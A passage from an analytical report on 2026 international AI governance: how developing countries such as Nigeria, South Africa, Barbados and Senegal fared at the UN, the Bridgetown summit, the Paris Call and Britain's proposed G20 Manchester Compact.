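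India might find it easier to accept a scheme like the one from Trager and colleagues, because national regulators would supervise their own companies. It would probably be easier still if India were on the board. But Jaishankar did not ask for a seat, and his principle would protect Indian developers even if India never got one.

Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivering a statement for President Bola Tinubu, said during the debate, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could help to wage war, but put equal stress on its value for health care, education, farming and government. The tone had clearly changed since Nigeria signed the warning about AI's risks at Bletchley three years before.

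The hopes behind that change vary widely. The World Bank has said AI could let developing countries achieve a century's development in a decade, if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates that, under the right conditions, AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4 per cent larger over ten years. Dunya News reports both claims. Even the smaller gain is attractive to a government with pressing needs, while a catastrophe caused by a foreign laboratory may seem remote.

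President Trump dismissed concerns about AI's risks as a "hoax" that same week, but Nigeria and the United States had different interests. The US government was resisting limits on its own companies. Nigeria has no frontier company to protect, and Shettima seemed to fear that other people's anxieties would keep useful technology from Nigerians. He might therefore object less than the US government to tests before release, as long as they did not delay Nigerian access for long.

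### The African answers

South Africa was the only African government that both signed the Call and, in the statements collected here, asked for a share in rule-making. It evidently thought frontier AI could be controlled while more countries gained a say in how. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules" for AI. He tied this to the continent's critical minerals, and wanted Africa to process more of them and develop more technology itself. South Africa also wanted the General Assembly to commit countries to developing a global framework (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*).

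The stake Lamola asked for, like adequate participation, could be a vote or something weaker. He asked for it on behalf of Africa, so his position would be compatible with a board on which a few African states represented the rest. That could suit South Africa, a natural candidate for such a seat. Senegal would have more reason to ask how the seat rotated and whether its holder had to consult anyone.

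Kenya had signed the Call, and Nigeria's leaders spoke of paranoia. DR Congo had not signed, but wanted a real part in writing standards. Five months earlier, the African Union's Peace and Security Council had called for African states to coordinate their positions. If a single African Union delegate had attended the threshold meeting about the California model, these four governments would probably have struggled to agree on instructions within a week. They might have agreed on money and access, which all of them want, but the meeting would have been about whether to delay a model.

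### Small states and universal rules

On the day Norway and Finland published the Call, Sebastian Bastian, a minister from the Bahamas, said elsewhere in New York that small island states should help design global AI initiatives instead of joining once others had finished the work, as The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports. He was discussing technology for predicting and surviving hurricanes, not frontier AI or the Call. His point also applies to the Call, because the text was already complete when the signatories opened it to other leaders, who could sign it but not add provisions on matters such as computing power.

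Bastian also suggested that Caribbean countries pool their technical expertise while each keeps control of critical decisions. This would fit the Call's second request quite well, because a shared Caribbean evaluation centre could examine a model and each government could decide separately whether to allow it. It would fit badly with a single regional vote on an international board, because the countries would then have to decide jointly.

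Türkiye's foreign minister was among the 22 who signed the Call, but its government wanted much more. A day later, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told the Assembly that a common legal framework for AI was long overdue and urged governments to move faster towards a UN convention. Every state could take part in negotiating a convention, but the text could still include tiers, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. States in the lower tier would at least have had the chance to bargain over the terms and to stay out.

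Secretary-General Guterres wanted developing countries to have an equal voice on AI, as on climate change. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, set a slightly different standard. Because AI will affect every state, she said, its rules must be ones that "every State has had the opportunity to shape". This rules out a finished text that other governments can only endorse, but it does not demand an equal vote. A board of twelve could meet her standard by showing that countries like Barbados had changed its rules, but merely receiving their comments would not be enough. Barbados was due to host the UN's scientific panel in November, which gave Mottley an early opportunity to press the point.

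## The Bridgetown summit and Britain's G20 plan, November 2026

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Its host, Mia Mottley, had told the General Assembly in September that every state should have a chance to shape the rules for AI. The summit fell between two more selective efforts. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France presented safety commitments that a group of leaders and AI companies had signed. On 30 November Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree through the G20 when Britain chairs it in 2027. All three favour independent checks on the most capable models, but they give developing countries very different roles in deciding how the checks would work.

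### What participants asked for in Bridgetown

The UN expected about 150 participants, some of them online. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the guests were to include ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, heads of AI safety institutes, members of the UN's scientific panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported that more than 250 people took part. Both figures count people, not countries, so they don't show how many developing countries were represented.

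The organisers planned no negotiated outcome, only pledges and calls to action. Governments therefore didn't have to settle a text among themselves, as they had for the Global Digital Compact. The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes three further requests from participants:

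- support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control;
- stronger institutions for managing and responding to AI risks, particularly in the Global South;
- a basic level of computing power for every country, through regional pools of processors that governments, businesses and philanthropies would help to provide.

The Call to Action is an appeal from a meeting. It has less standing than a General Assembly resolution, and no government has to carry it out. Companies and campaigners also took part, so a government's presence in Bridgetown does not prove that it agreed with every line.

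The first request is similar to the Norwegian and Finnish call of September, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by then. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded that call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. But the September signatories had not mentioned computing power, which was one of the main requests in Bridgetown.

In a regional pool, twelve West African governments could buy the 1,500 chips that the university in Dakar once tried to order, and each use the whole cluster for one month a year. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a month would yield about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which is ample for adapting an open model to Wolof. That is about a sixtieth of the 10^26 at which the invented board of twelve required a licence, but more than the 10^24 that Trager and colleagues gave as an example.

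Pooling might also make the board's export rule easier to meet, because the twelve governments could set up one regulator for the board to approve. But if the exporting state still refused, twelve countries would go without chips instead of one. The country that hosted the machines could also cut off its neighbours in a dispute, so the members would need to agree beforehand on who controls access.

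### Why Mottley ties safety to inclusion

Mottley argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, so safety and inclusion are inseparable. The argument starts from Barbados's reliance on imported AI. If a bank there adopts a foreign model, a test in California may not have covered the bank's software, local law or the way its customers speak, so somebody in Barbados has to be able to check how the model handles them. A country without access to the skills and computing power needed for such checks is less safe, however careful the developer was.

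Figures from the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, support her. He said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams in total and low-income countries have six. The World Bank puts roughly 25 countries in the low-income group, so at least about three-quarters of them must have no team of their own. Barbados is a high-income country, and its difficulty is mainly its small size.

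Mottley also wanted small states to have some power over the companies. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that she was asked whether a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and called the switch a "condition of the sale".

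Such a switch is fairly easy to imagine for a model that customers use over the internet. The contract would oblige the company to suspend service in Barbados when the government ordered it. The switch would be much less useful against a model that people had already downloaded, or an agent attacking from abroad that nobody in Barbados had bought. Liability covers such an attack better, although a Barbadian court would need help from courts elsewhere to collect from a company with no assets on the island. A company might also reject the contract terms because the market is so small. Companies would be more likely to accept the clause if Caribbean governments all insisted on it.

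Some people think talk of safety holds development back. Nigeria's vice president came close to saying this in September, when he refused to surrender his country's technological future to "paranoia". In Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said by video that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread more quickly, especially in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI, so his call for faster spread should be treated with some caution. Robert Chase, a Barbadian columnist, took a position somewhere between the two in Barbados Today's *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026). He treated developers' warnings as serious, but his own thoughts were "closer to home".

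The disagreement is real when testing takes time. If Senegal's health ministry wants a chatbot that gives malaria advice in Wolof, people could die while it waits a year for a test laboratory, but they could also die if the chatbot gets doses wrong. A small trial in a few clinics, with nurses checking the answers, would give the ministry some evidence without stopping the project. The people running the trial would also learn skills the ministry needs to use AI at all. According to The Tribune, the Bahamian minister Sebastian Bastian made a similar point in September, when he warned that access would mean little without the capacity to use and sustain the technology.

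So Mottley has a good answer to the charge of delay, at least for the kind of safety work she was describing. She wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and she wasn't asking anyone to slow down. Her answer works less well for a limit on frontier training, which might delay useful models for everybody. Her argument also doesn't settle who should make international rules. A competent regulator in Bridgetown could refuse a dangerous model, but Barbados would need market power, allies or a vote to make the developer train a different one.

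### Guterres's framework and the question of who decides

Secretary-General Guterres asked governments for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for every country to apply them. Reports differ on how much he asked for and how soon. The UN's own news service quotes him as asking member states to "begin discussions", while Xinhua reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year, which would require more of them.

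Gill had said three days earlier that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. That makes the framework easier to accept but harder to reconcile with independent oversight of frontier models, because an overseer needs some right to see the model. If the framework relied on national law for that right, American officials would oversee American laboratories, and Senegal would only be able to read the results. If governments created an international overseer, they would have to decide who appointed it and what happened when a company refused to cooperate.

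Guterres said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He also said that the UN had the legitimacy to lead because it was the only body where the whole world is represented. The next day he told the Security Council that the Global Dialogue "gives every country a voice in governing AI", and that governments must use it and the panel to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

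These reports of his remarks include no voting rule, and he didn't propose a small deciding board. His principle that exposed countries should have a voice would rule out a body that never consulted Senegal, but it might permit one that consulted Senegal and then ignored its views. His wording is weaker than the G77's demand in May for a part in "decision-making processes", though he clearly wanted the universal forum to do more than hold debates.

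In support of the UN's role, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That cannot be literally true. It would mean that only 52 of the 163 countries that sent delegations had done so before. But 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration by March, and at least 60 or so of them must have been in Geneva, since only about thirty UN members missed the session. He may have been thinking of narrower initiatives, like those behind the 2024 count of 118 excluded countries.

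Guterres's timing is also awkward because he leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to press governments for the framework. By November 2027, a year after the summit, governments also have to agree on the dialogue's "common understandings" and begin the review of the Compact. They could save small delegations a good deal of work by negotiating the framework in those talks instead of opening new ones.

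### Other routes to AI capacity

The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on capacity-building, in which it found that frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). Countries can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own, including narrow systems for a single task. The panel said they should choose based on the problem, the available resources and national priorities. It considered the wider productivity gains from frontier models still uncertain.

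Whichever route a country takes, it needs data, suitable computing power, skills and institutions. The panel thought data was the most valuable of these to reuse, although it attracts the least investment. Carefully checked Wolof recordings, for example, could help train a speech system this year, test a foreign chatbot next year and improve a better open model after that. Processors lose value much faster. The panel also concluded that developers can adapt open language models at modest cost using rented computing power and good local data.

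The panel's evidence ought to reduce the fear of being shut out. The university in Dakar may not need 1,500 chips of its own to get a useful Wolof model, so an export refusal would do less damage than it first appeared. Senegal would also have less reason to accept a bad seat in return for access to frontier systems, which slightly improves its bargaining position even without a vote.

It does less to reduce dependence on suppliers, since countries that rent computing power or use open models still depend on them. A board of twelve could also ban the open release of capable models if it considered this too dangerous, which would close the route the panel recommends. A country that follows this advice should therefore care a great deal about who makes the rules for open models, even if it never plans to train a large one.

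The panel also wrote that countries taking these routes could "sidestep many AI risks". That is plausible for risks from the systems they choose. A farming ministry that uses a small model to recognise crop disease doesn't have to worry that the model will hack a bank. But someone else's frontier agent could still attack the ministry. For this reason, the panel paired its advice with a call for effective guardrails on frontier models before and during deployment. Providing those guardrails is largely up to the companies and the states that host them.

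The brief also carries a political risk, because a leading state could cite it to argue that poorer countries don't need the best models and should be content with small ones. The panel did not say that. It advised countries on what they can do with limited means and left them free to ask for more.

The brief may help Mottley's argument most on local testing. According to allAfrica, AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Countries that test systems in their own languages can show where the systems fail. Senegal could then bring evidence as well as a request to a deciding body.

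### The Paris commitments

Macron's meeting was much smaller. He counted around 50 participants in Paris and online, including heads of government, leaders of the main AI laboratories and researchers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. He said they backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers, all of which Barbados might well have asked for.

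The companies went somewhat further than they had in New Delhi in February. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA objected that the Call lacked enforcement power. A shutdown mechanism is not the same as Mottley's kill switch, because if only the company can use it, the Barbadian government still has to ask the company to shut the system down.

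The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) supports wide access to AI. In the Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories also state that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is true, but it gives the UN the same standing as a state or a company, whereas Guterres wanted the UN to lead.

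Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the frontier commitments by the time of the Bridgetown summit. It is unclear from these counts whether any developing country signed. France, Canada and the Netherlands were among the signatories, so even if the other 15 leaders all came from the G77, they would represent at most one in eight of the group's members. The United Arab Emirates joined a French declaration on AI that week, but that declaration was about protecting children and had dozens of signatories (The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026)), so it shouldn't count as support for the frontier commitments.

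In his message to Bridgetown, Macron suggested making agreement to the principles a condition of market access, which could provide the enforcement they lack. This would be gentler on Senegal than the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues. The condition would fall on companies rather than countries, so Senegal wouldn't lose trade for lacking a regulator, though it would still live with principles that others had chosen.

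### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham announced his plan to a committee of the British Parliament a day after the leaders of his government's AI Security Institute sent him a letter. They warned that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and that there was no reliable evidence that present techniques could keep more capable systems safe (Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out four subjects for the Manchester Compact: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

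After Macron's meeting in Paris, Britain wanted to take international AI norms to the G20 in Manchester, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). This route resembles the one that led to the American resolution of March 2024, which developing countries could amend once it reached the General Assembly. It isn't clear whether Britain plans to give them a similar chance to make amendments after Manchester.

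| | Paris Call | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | Voluntary commitments, already signed | A British proposal |
| Who has a seat | 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders, by Macron's count | 19 states, the EU and the African Union |
| G77 members with their own seat | At most a small minority of the group | Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa |
| Power to block the text | None for a government that didn't help to write it | Any member, if the G20 works by consensus |

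The G20's membership is restricted, but developing countries have real influence there. China, Mexico and Türkiye are also members, and the African Union's seat gives Senegal indirect representation. More than 70 G77 members, among them Barbados, Pakistan and Bangladesh, have neither their own seat nor representation through the African Union. They would not be even in a consultative tier unless Britain invited them. Geoffrey Hanley, the acting prime minister of St Kitts and Nevis, which has no meaningful role in the G20, had asked in September for small island states to have a meaningful role in shaping AI (ZIZ Broadcasting Corporation's *Hanley Urges Voice for Small States in AI Future* (2026)).

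G20 membership doesn't guarantee a place at the summit either. In November 2025 President Trump said that the United States would not invite South Africa to the 2026 G20 summit. A host can thus exclude a full member, roughly as a tiered design excludes every country in its lower tier.

Consensus lets India or the African Union hold out for computing power or finance in return for agreeing to independent checks, but it also lets the United States block the whole plan. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump had already rejected Burnham's push for global rules by September. In early December the Greek outlet Enikos, relaying a Politico report, described a "coalition of the willing" that had to cope with American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies (*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, 2026).

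Such a coalition would be worse for developing countries than the G20 in one respect, because a government that disliked the text could stay out but could no longer stop the others from adopting it. If the members then made their checks a condition of market access, a country's companies might have to follow the rules even if it stayed out. Brazil or India could still bargain over joining, because their markets would make the coalition stronger. Senegal would have to hope that the African Union would bargain on its behalf.

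Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A developing country could reasonably ask which of the four subjects Britain is ready to put into its own law first.

Neither the G77 nor the African Union had responded collectively to the plan by early December. It was only a few days old, and both groups need time to agree on a position, so their silence is very weak evidence of whether they would accept it.
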